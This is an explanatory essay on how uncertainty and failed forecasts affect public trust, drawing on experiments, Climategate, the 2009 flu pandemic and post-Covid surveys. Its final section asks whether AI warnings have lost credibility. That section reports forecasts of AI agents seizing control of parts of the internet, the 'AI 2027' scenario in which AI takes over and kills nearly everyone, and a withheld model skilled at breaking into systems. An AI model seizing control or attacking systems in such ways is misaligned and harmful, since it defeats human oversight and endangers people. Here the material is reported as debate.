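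In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024) showed 800 people a statement from a fictional health authority that a new vaccine had no apparent link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version admitted no uncertainty, one admitted it without giving a reason, and two explained it, either by saying that few people had received the vaccine so far or that tracking patients was difficult. Participants then saw new evidence that the statement was wrong. Those who had read an admission of uncertainty lost less trust in the authority, and explaining the uncertainty did no harm. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and Dries told Undark that the set-up was very artificial.

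In all three experiments the authority had been too reassuring, so none involved schools closed or weddings cancelled because of an unnecessary warning. People may forgive a candid authority for overestimating a vaccine's benefits but still resent an equally candid one whose alarm cost them months of income. The snow experiments do include needless precautions, but a closure there meant losing only two points.

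### The temptation to sound certain

Sounding certain can increase public support at first. In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how people respond to uncertainty in Covid-19 models. Playing down the uncertainty raised support for policies based on the models. Some messages did this by emphasising the most alarming projections, as *The Atlantic* did when it described Georgia's reopening as an "experiment in human sacrifice". According to Laboratory News' *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science*, these messages increased support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people with less knowledge of science.

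But later reversals of projections could reduce that gain or even lower trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also eroded trust in some of the experiments, so the results partly support both sides. Kreps told PsyPost, in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust*, that scientists should present models as "simplifications of reality" and as their best estimate.

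Kreps and Kriner also varied who criticised the models. Criticism by Democrats lowered trust more than criticism by Republicans, which had little effect. They suggest, in Lab Manager's account, that the public did not expect Democrats to attack the models, while Republican leaders had been sending mixed messages about the science. This resembles Zhang's finding that *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden reduced trust in the journal most among people who had not expected it. It also means that critics who quote a candid forecaster's caveats do damage mainly when the audience had counted them as supporters.

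### Newer tests of the cost

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that stating uncertainty usually does little harm to trust when people first hear it. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. In many of them, the supposedly certain text also contained words such as "about" or "maybe", which could have hidden a difference, but the seven studies without serious flaws gave the same result.

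This neither confirms nor contradicts the vaccine experiments. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026) notes that nearly all the pooled studies measured trust immediately after people read the text, so they show how much trust is lost at first by stating uncertainty, but very little about how much trust this preserves when the forecast fails.

The effect also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12). Wording also matters. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, in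 which giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in Covid-19 statistics but not in their source. Saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

The audience's existing views also matter. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to dislike admitted doubt more when the evidence supported what they already believed. A caveat may sound evasive to someone already frightened of a virus but honest to a sceptic. If so, someone who issues warnings mainly to worried supporters will get the impression that admitting uncertainty loses trust, even though it might win over people outside that audience.

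The clearest drawback of stating uncertainty is that people become less willing to act. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports randomised trials in Norway and the United States that asked people whether they would wear glasses to protect themselves against Covid-19 if cases surged. Reporting the uncertainty of the evidence made them less likely to say they would. In Norway, one version also made the information seem less trustworthy, but the drop in the United States was much smaller and could be due to chance. Doing less when the evidence for a measure is weak is sensible, so this is a drawback only for an official who wanted to persuade people regardless.

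### Whether the doubt survives retelling

Stating uncertainty in advance can protect trust only among people who hear about it. Journalists mostly left out the CDC's hopeful Ebola scenario and the IPCC's caveat about ice sheets, and predictions of climate catastrophe had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty. *Dealing With Uncertain Futures* (2026), a systematic review of research on pandemic and climate models, notes that the groups who interpret such projections often have their own motives.

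The public may then blame everyone involved. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that roughly a third of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines. Most of these people thought that important information was missing, including about uncertainties. They may have come up with these explanations partly in hindsight. Still, someone who remembers a confident claim from the evening news is unlikely to check whether the original paper was more careful.

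Retelling can also make a harmless statement of uncertainty harmful. If a modeller gives a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day and a minister says that nobody really knows, the public hears the vague kind of doubt that lowered trust in the 12-country study. If a headline gives only the 6,000, the forecast sounds certain, and the modeller will look wrong when the peak is 300.

Politicians have less reason to leave out the range than they may think. In Batteux and colleagues' experiment, a government representative lost no trust by giving the candid version of the announcement. Leaving out the range is tempting because of the quick gain in support that Kreps and Kriner found, which benefits a minister now but may hurt a health agency later.

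None of these experiments had a minister or newspaper relay the candid forecast before it failed, so nobody knows how much stating uncertainty protects trust in that case. Forecasters can at least make the uncertainty hard to remove by putting the probability in the same sentence as the advice, as in "We think there is a 10% chance of a severe epidemic, which is enough to justify making a vaccine now." A journalist who quotes that advice will probably quote the number too, while a caveat on page ten of a technical report is much easier to leave out.

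## How trust recovers after a failed forecast

Once a confident forecast has failed, the forecaster can wait for people to forget, get later forecasts right, or admit the error and correct it. There is some evidence on each approach, but much of it comes from other kinds of scientific embarrassment, and researchers have seldom followed the same people from before a failed forecast until years after it.

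### Climategate and the glacier date

In November 2009, a few weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers released more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. In the most quoted one, from 1999, the climate scientist Phil Jones mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring measurements, though many people thought he meant temperature. These measurements track thermometer readings well until about 1960 and then diverge from them. Jones had used thermometer readings to cover the gap in a graph. A review led by Muir Russell in 2010 found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty, but criticised their lack of openness and called the graph misleading.

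In the affair that journalists named Climategate, climate scientists were accused of dishonesty, like the boy who cried wolf, rather than of an unlucky forecast. No forecast had failed, although the affair is often cited as a case of failed climate forecasts.

The IPCC's 2007 report said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation charity WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview with a glaciologist, and the IPCC did not check it properly. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick could not melt that fast. When an Indian government paper questioned the claim of rapid melting in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010, 25 years before the forecast date, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated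 and expressed regret.

In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013) compared national US surveys from autumn 2008 and around the start of 2010. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists for information about it fell from 83% to 74%. They found that Climategate had contributed to both declines, but they also pointed to the recession, abnormal weather and a fall in news coverage.

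Fewer than a third of respondents had heard of the emails, and about half of those said the story had lowered their trust in scientists. That is roughly one American in seven, and probably an upper limit, since some of them will have distrusted climate scientists already. Trust fell mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. The interviews ended in early January 2010, before the IPCC's correction, so these figures are almost no evidence of how the glacier date affected trust.

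Belief recovered slowly. The same research group found that 61% of Americans thought global warming was happening in June 2010. By September 2012 the share was 70%, almost the same as before Climategate. The economy had improved by then and the summer of 2012 was very hot, so forgetting may not explain the whole recovery.

*Public interest in climate change over the past decade* (Anderegg and Goldsmith, 2014) used web search records and found a much shorter effect. Searches that suggested scepticism about climate change rose sharply around both the email affair and the glacier correction, but the effect lasted no more than a few months. Web searches measure curiosity, though, and someone can stop searching for a scandal and still hold it against the scientists. The two events were also only two months apart, so it is hard to separate their effects. There is good evidence that public attention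 to the glacier error faded quickly, but no good measure of how far the error itself reduced trust.

### The flu pandemic of 2009

The H1N1 flu pandemic is a closer match for the fable. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June 2009, and governments ordered vaccine for much of their populations. In July, the British government's worst-case estimate was 65,000 deaths. It lowered this to 19,000 in September and 1,000 by the end of the year. About 460 people died in Britain. Worldwide, laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, which is similar to an ordinary flu season. An unusually large share of the dead were young.

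For *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Switzerland* (2012), Bangerter, Krings and colleagues mailed a survey to 2,400 members of the Swiss public in spring 2009 and again a year later, and 602 people answered both times. Trust fell in almost all the institutions they asked about, which included the WHO, the Swiss government and medical organisations. Most respondents thought the H1N1 vaccine might have unknown or undesirable side effects.

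Surveying the same people twice avoids the faulty memories that weaken many surveys about Covid-19. But three in four people did not complete the study, and it had no comparison group that had lived through a year without a pandemic. The study ended in 2010, so it shows that trust fell but not whether it recovered. Trust in health authorities may have been unusually high when a frightening new virus had just appeared, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal.

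French surveys cover a longer period. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used them on fewer than one person in ten. Peretti-Watel and colleagues reported in 2013 that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general had risen from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. By 2016 about three in four were favourable again, so much, but not all, of the damage had faded within six years. A mild pandemic, a wasteful purchase and fears about a new vaccine came at once, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

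The American risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argued in 2010 that the WHO was hurt less by raising the alarm than by how it defended the alarm afterwards. In his view, it had good reason to warn people, but should have said early and plainly that the pandemic was turning out to be mild. The WHO insisted that severity had never been part of its definition of a pandemic. That was true of its formal criteria, but until May 2009 a page on its website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illness. The WHO changed the page without explanation, and critics then accused it of rewriting the definition to help vaccine makers.

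A committee that reviewed the WHO's response supported much of this in 2011. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the account of the 1976 swine flu programme. The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions, but thought the agency's reluctance to admit its part in the confusion had fed suspicion.

Sandman's argument explains why accusations against the WHO lasted longer than the pandemic, but it can't explain the whole loss of trust. The Swiss survey found that trust had already fallen by spring 2010, before the most damaging official and journalistic reports appeared that June, although the accusations had begun in the winter. Researchers also can't test whether trust would have fallen less if the WHO had been more candid in 2009.

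### What has happened to trust since 2020

Long-running surveys that span the Covid-19 pandemic show how far trust can move in a few years. They do not isolate the effect of a failed forecast, because people lived through many forecasts, some too high and some too low, as well as lockdowns, vaccines and more than a million deaths in the United States alone.

*An anchor in troubled times* analyses telephone surveys in Germany of about 1,000 people each. The share who trusted science and research somewhat or completely rose from 46% in September 2019 to 73% in April 2020, then fell to 60% by that November. Nearly all the movement was among the undecided, whose share fell from 46% to 21% and then rose to 31%. The share who distrusted science stayed between 6% and 9%.

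So most Germans whose trust faded in 2020 seem to have become undecided, not hostile. The share of Germans who agreed that scientists' frequent mistakes were a reason to distrust them was 20% before the pandemic and 17% in November 2020. But the share who thought it was not up to scientists to get involved in politics rose from 29% to 44%.

Wissenschaft im Dialog, a German science communication organisation, polls the public on trust in science every year. Its *Science barometer 2025* (2025) shows that trust stayed at 61% or 62% in 2021 and 2022, fell to 56% in 2023 and was 54% in 2025, the same as in 2018. People with less formal education were back at their pre-pandemic levels of trust, while 72% of the most educated still trusted science, more than before 2020. The 2025 poll used an online panel for the first time, but a parallel telephone survey gave almost the same overall figure, 53%.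 According to the organisation's *WiD-Lunchtalk* (2026), an invitation to a discussion in November, the 2026 results confirmed that trust was in good shape.

In the United States the loss was larger and has lasted. In January 2019, before the pandemic, 86% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest, according to Yeager's *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows*. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* puts the figure at 87% in April 2020 and 77% in its latest survey, published in January 2026. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports a low of 73% in 2023, so Americans have regained 4 of the 14 points they lost.

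| Survey question | Before the pandemic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: trust science somewhat or completely | 46% (2019) | 73% in April | 54% |
| US: at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 86% (2019) | 87% in April | 77% |
| US: a great deal of confidence in medical scientists | 35% (2019) | 43% in April | 29% |
| 108 countries: some or a lot of trust in science | 77% (2018) | 80% | 72% |

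Forgetting alone can't explain the American figures. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, and has barely changed in the four years since. If people simply forgot, Republicans should have regained some confidence by now. In the latest survey, 65% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. A failed forecast is not an obvious cause either, since both groups heard the same ones. Americans also lost confidence between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including the military, journalists and business leaders.

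How much trust seems to have changed also depends on the starting year. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists rose from 24% in 2016 to 43% in April 2020, then fell to 29% by October 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share with at least a fair amount of confidence, though, fell from 84% in 2016 to 79% in 2025.

The widest survey, by the health research foundation Wellcome (2026), covered more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) compares answers from the 108 countries surveyed in 2018, 2020 and 2025. The share of people with little or no trust in science was 13% in both 2018 and 2020 and rose to 19% in 2025. The share with a lot of trust in scientists rose from 34% to 43%, then fell to 32%.

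The survey does not explain why trust fell, according to Wellcome's head of public initiatives, but some of its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that failed forecasts were the main cause. Trust in science has declined in Africa in every survey since 2018, with no rise in 2020. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation blamed the decline on vaccine shortages and research that doesn't meet local needs. Across all 140 countries, 39% of people living comfortably trusted science a lot, compared with 20% of those who were struggling.

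The United States is an exception to the worldwide decline in trust. *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans trust science a lot, compared with 26% of people overall. *Vertrauen in Wissenschaft sinkt weltweit* (Schröder, Dreyer and Nagels, 2026) notes that American trust has risen. This seems to contradict Pew, but Wellcome asked about science, while Pew asked whether scientists act in the public's best interests. Americans may well have become warier of scientists but not of science, as did people who had lived through earlier epidemics. The surveys' methods also differ, and Wellcome has no figures between 2020 and 2025.

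The pattern in Germany and Switzerland looks more like ordinary fading. *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2025* (Schäfer, Mede and Metag, 2025) found that 60% of people in Switzerland trusted science strongly or very strongly. That figure was stable, though the share of sceptics had grown slightly. Switzerland was not distrustful of science 16 years after the mild pandemic of 2009, whatever effect the pandemic had on trust in its health institutions.

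### Winning trust back with better forecasts

When people don't forget a failed forecast, forecasters can try to regain their trust by getting the next one right. *Socio-meteorology* includes a mathematical model of how this might work for floods in a simulated riverside community. Each year, forecasters issue a warning if the chance of a flood passes a set threshold, and residents respond according to how prepared they are. Preparedness is the average of two numbers, one for the community's memory of past floods and one for its trust in the warnings.

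Preparedness determines how much a warning reduces flood damage. At a preparedness of 1, a flood that follows a warning does a fifth of the damage it would otherwise have done. At 0.5 it does about 45%, and at 0 the warning makes no difference. Memory jumps after a damaging flood and then fades by 2.8% a year, so half of it is gone after about 24 years. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a flood that came without a warning. It does not change in a year with neither a flood nor a warning.

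Suppose memory is steady at 0.4 and trust starts at 0.8. Preparedness is then 0.6, and a flood with a warning does 38% of its potential damage. After five false alarms, trust has fallen to 0.3 and preparedness to 0.35, so the same flood does 50% more damage (57% of its potential), even though the warning is just as accurate.

The forecasters would have to predict five floods correctly to restore the lost trust. In the version of the model with low defences, the river floods in about two years out of five, so recovery takes at least 12 years. With high defences it floods about once in 21 years, and recovery takes more than a century, even if the forecasters catch every flood and never raise another false alarm. People who forecast pandemics or large earthquakes also get very few chances to be right, so if trust doesn't recover by itself, the loss of trust from one bad run could last longer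 than their careers.

But the model probably makes trust too fragile. With equal steps up and down, trust grows only if hits outnumber false alarms and misses combined. About three in four US tornado warnings are false, so under the model, trust in them would have fallen to nothing long ago. Survey results are mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, but even the surveys that show an effect do not show a collapse. For trust to hold steady at that ratio, a hit would have to add about three times as much as a false alarm takes away. The villager judged the boy in roughly this way, giving one correct warning more weight than two false alarms. *Socio-meteorology* acknowledges that its treatment of trust is simple and not fully supported by data.

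The model also covers the opposite case, in which a false alarm removes eight times as much trust as a hit adds. Forecasters then do best by warning less often. If a miss removes eight times as much instead, they should warn more often. Which assumption is right matters most when forecasts are accurate, because inaccurate forecasters can adjust their warning threshold only slightly before they lose too many hits. Nobody has measured which one is right for floods.

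There is little real evidence on whether later success restores trust after a failed forecast. The British survey in which trust in drug companies rose more when the example was Pfizer is encouraging, but Pfizer was not recovering from a failed forecast.

### Admitting the error

Sandman's advice to concede the error early assumes that people think better of experts who do so. *Britain talks trust in science* (2026), a report by More in Common and Wellcome, suggests that the British public wants such admissions. It found that many people remembered being spoken to during the pandemic with an over-confidence that later proved damaging. They still had faith in science itself but were paying closer attention to how scientists behave.

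Experiments mostly support admitting mistakes, though they concern flaws in research, not failed forecasts. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies in which 754 people read about researchers who did or did not criticise their own work and commit to reforms. People found the self-critical researchers more trustworthy and credible, and were more willing to engage with science afterwards. Researchers who rejected reforms lost credibility.

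Admitting a mistake may still make a scientist seem less expert. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2016), in *Disclose your flaws!*, had people read a science blog post and then learn of a flaw in it. Readers thought the blogger less expert once they knew about the flaw, but rated his honesty and goodwill higher if he had pointed it out himself than if someone else had. A forecaster who has raised a false alarm is probably still better off admitting it, since suspicion of a lie does much more harm than suspicion of a mistake.

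Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) had a gloomier result in *No Replication, No Trust?* People trusted psychology less after learning that psychologists had repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the same results. The researchers tried to repair the damage by telling people that psychologists had become more transparent, explaining why experiments had failed, or reporting that later experiments could be repeated successfully. None of these clearly restored trust, though the studies could have missed small effects. If trust simply followed the record, news of later success should have worked, but it didn't help much.

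The two sets of results are compatible, because an expert who admits an error can be trusted more than one who denies it and still be trusted less than before the error. Altenmüller and colleagues compared people who admit a problem with people who don't, while Wingen and colleagues asked whether reform restores trust to its earlier level.

Who admits the mistake may also matter. After one false alarm, the villager had 500 good boys and 900 poor ones left, so the chance that the boy was good was 36%. Suppose that good boys admit a mistake 80% of the time and poor boys 40%. Then 400 good boys and 360 poor ones will admit it, and the chance that a boy who admits it is good rises to 53%, slightly higher than before the false alarm. For a boy who denies it, the chance is only 16%. If the shepherd makes every boy apologise, an apology gives no information about the boy, and the chance stays at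 36%. A researcher's own confession is more like the voluntary apology, while an announcement that a whole profession has reformed is more like the compulsory one. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning would explain why the experiments disagree.

Direct evidence about corrected forecasts is mostly anecdotal. The weather forecaster who apologised for the New York snowstorm forecast got a friendly response on social media. After the glacier error, the IPCC adopted a formal procedure for handling possible errors in its reports, but nobody has shown that this changed what the public thinks of it. In the vaccine experiments, officials who had admitted uncertainty lost less trust when they turned out to be wrong, but this evidence concerns what to say before an error.

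#### Letting the public set the alert

A different approach is to explain false alarms by having people make the forecaster's decision themselves. *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) tested this with a game about flood alerts in France, where the weather service sets a colour for each area, from green through yellow and orange to red. Floods that killed 15 people in the Aude region in October 2018 prompted the idea. The alert stayed at orange until six in the morning, when several towns were already under water. A representative of the interior ministry said that forecasters used orange so often that people ignored it, but Aude had had only three earlier orange alerts for rain and flooding that year, the last a few days before.

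In the full game, players choose the alert colour each day from an uncertain rain forecast, then see how residents' trust changes and how many evacuate. Adam tested an online questionnaire that imitated the game, asking people about their own behaviour before and after it. The share who said they would always be vigilant, even after false alerts, rose from 59% to 68%. More people also recognised how hard it is to choose the right colour. Intentions to prepare the house or move the car fell slightly for orange alerts but rose for red ones.

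The result directly concerns false alarms, but the evidence is weak. Adam received 80 answers, but the published percentages match a group of 68 or 34 people, so the rise represents at most six people. The study had no comparison group, and respondents answered the same questions twice within a few minutes, so they could have guessed what the researcher hoped to see. Adam recruited respondents through personal and professional contacts, and many had recently lived through the floods. Adam also acknowledges that people may not do under stress what they say they will do.

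The game also depends on people being willing to play it. Participants rated it useful, at 4.2 out of 5, but somewhat boring, and people who no longer trust flood alerts may be the least likely to try it. Adam hopes to use it in schools, where people would learn about the forecaster's problem before a false alarm gives them a reason for resentment.

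## Whether warnings about AI have lost credibility

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Coxon's post as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement about safety from leading AI companies since 2023. Critics could therefore say that AI researchers had been raising false alarms for years.

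### The charge

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that campaigners who said AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) was imminent undermined their own aim of slowing AI down. He thinks they gave AI's makers free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. He still wants much more work on safety, and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

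Other critics call the warnings marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product, since customers will assume that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can also do routine tasks such as handling their email. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks that executives talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 observed one. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writes that the public no longer knows what to believe.

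Marcus accuses the forecasters of poor judgement. The marketing charge is closer to an accusation of lying, which usually does more damage to trust, and it is also hard to test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 11 September warning that companies had lost their grip on the pace of progress. *Who owns the AI alarm?* (Specht, 2026) points out that the essay appeared days before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. A worried chief executive and a cynical one might both have published it then, so the essay is weak evidence of Amodei's motives. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, because a cynic would have had less reason to give up the job.

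The strategy would also be odd, because companies often frighten people about a rival's product, as Thomas Edison did when he campaigned against alternating current, but rarely about their own. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. He takes the contrast as a sign that AI companies have invented a new trick, but it could equally mean that some of their staff are frightened. Neither explanation shows whether the danger is real.

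The broadest charge is that other scientists had already lost the public's trust by the time AI researchers needed it. Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, writes that after pandemic messaging and "shifting climate deadlines" even sincere warnings sound false. She gives the example of her seaside house, which is still standing although she recalls Al Gore saying the tides would swallow it. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists older failed forecasts, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear world war.

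Defenders of the warnings can cite Covid-19 as a different precedent. *It’s time to cry wolf over AI* (Friedman, 2026) opened with Donald Trump's remark in 2020 that the coronavirus would "miraculously" go away by April. Raw Story's *Trump’s ‘unrestrained ignorance’ is leaving Americans exposed to new 'viruses'* (2026) summarises another Friedman column, published six days later, which criticised Trump's dismissal of AI risks and the weakening of public health defences. Covid-19 is an example of mistaken reassurance and Morgenthau's war of mistaken alarm, but neither helps much in estimating the danger from AI.

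### What the warnings claimed

A better test is to look at what people who warned about AI actually said. Some described a harm that might happen, some asked for a precaution, some gave a date and some gave a probability. Amodei gave a date in his essay, writing that within six to twelve months AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could be capable of seizing control of large parts of the internet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

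| Warning | Kind of claim | When it can be checked | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019 | Possible harm | No date given | Little known misuse of GPT-2 itself |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Call for precaution | No date given | No forecast to fail, and no pause |
| *AI 2027* scenario, 2025 | Dated forecast | End of 2027 | Not yet due, but its authors expected a later date |
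| Amodei's essay, 2026 | Dated forecast | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Hubinger's estimate, 2026 | Probability of extinction | 2036 | Not yet due, and very hard to test |

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse at scale. It said it was not sure this was the right decision. Headline writers called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

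The headlines about GPT-2 in 2019 are a fair example of a false alarm. OpenAI's own claim was more modest, and delaying the full release by nine months was a small precaution against a harm that nobody could yet measure. People have since misused much better models in the ways OpenAI listed, so its worry was reasonable but early.

#### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Serazio quotes the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The institute did not predict a disaster by any date in the letter, and companies have since released many stronger models without a disaster.

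That record is strong evidence against anyone who expected the next model or two to be catastrophic, but very weak evidence against signatories who feared later systems. Critics have a stronger case against some specific proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, another non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released Llama 2, which exceeded that level, with no sign of catastrophe. People will reasonably remember a threshold set far too low as an exaggerated alarm, even though a threshold for regulation is not a forecast.

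#### Dated forecasts

*AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. The forecasters called the scenario plausible, and some of them already thought a later date was more likely. In November 2025 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the story and put his own estimate at around 2030. A month later, the group's new model also gave later dates.

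Putting a year in the title was a mistake if the aim was for people to remember the uncertainty. If 2027 ends quietly, critics will say that the forecast failed, and a reply about median estimates will persuade few of them. But revising the forecast was good practice, just as snow forecasters who changed course kept more trust than those who stuck to an error. The revision may even have gone too far. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) put the figure at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

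The clearest failure among famous dated forecasts is about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand. Bolt (2026) cited this failure to argue against AI warnings in general in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative website Townhall in the week that Coxon resigned. The failure is a good reason to discount Hinton's predictions about the job market, but a weaker reason to discount his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, which depends on how controllable AI will be and not on how hospitals divide up work. In 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so that forecast can't fail until 2043.

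The known record doesn't support the writer Casey Mock's claim, quoted in Marcus's essay, that the doomers' predictions have been wrong almost without exception. When one sympathetic writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, nobody supplied one that qualified. The search was weak, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them already agreed with the writer. But critics had a strong motive to produce examples, and they mostly cited calls for regulation instead. Several of Jones's examples, such as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone in two years, are broken promises, which show that technology executives forecast badly but aren't false alarms.

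#### Probabilities of extinction

Someone who accurately warns of a 5% chance of disaster will usually look foolish for a long time, and a 10% chance of extinction is even harder to judge because it can be tested only once. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's 10% estimate and an estimate of zero are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, they should still give the 10% estimate a 47% probability of being right, only slightly less than the original 50%. If the choice had been between zero and a 90% chance of extinction, the probability of the 90% estimate would have fallen from 50% to 9%. A safe decade should therefore hurt the credibility of people who say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone by a given date, but hardly affect that of people who say 10%.

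The outcome can't show whether a probability estimate was right, so it is fair to ask for the reasons behind it. Jones complains that journalists repeated the round figures without asking for evidence. Hubinger's stated reason was that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling AI that far surpasses people. Outsiders can check this claim because it is about the present, and it would matter even if 10% is the wrong figure.

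Experts don't agree on how dangerous advanced AI is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 people, which suggests that most researchers are not worried about such a threat. Both findings can be true, because someone may think a disaster is unlikely and spend little time worrying about it. Experts were less divided over some other scares. When a Hawaiian man sued in 2008 to stop a particle collider that he thought might destroy the Earth, physicists overwhelmingly said that it was safe.

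### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI systems improved on standard tests much faster than forecasters expected, and that experts underestimated progress even more. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13% a year later, and it solved 50%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians chose to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the set's release in November 2024.

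Sceptics made the same mistake. In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that predictions of AGI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test". He listed tasks that chatbots did badly, such as counting letters and following the rules of chess, and saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. By October 2026 an OpenAI system had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. The deadline for Marcus's own forecast, that AGI would not arrive by 2028, has not yet passed.

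These surprises strengthen the case for listening to people who took AI seriously early. Some who dismissed the worry a decade ago now say they were wrong, because the people who worried had foreseen how important the technology would become. But being right about the speed of progress does not show that they were right about the danger.

### Claude Mythos: from alarm to policy

The best recent example of alarm followed by policy is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release widely because it was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems, and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. In a news report reproduced by the blog Moon of Alabama (2026), the company said it was limiting access because of safety and security concerns. The eleven partners it named were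 all American, and Britain was the only other country with access. The governor of the Bank of England warned publicly about the risk, and Canada's finance minister compared it to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route.

Some people saw Anthropic's warnings about AI as a publicity stunt. According to West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that the company should win a Nobel Prize in marketing.

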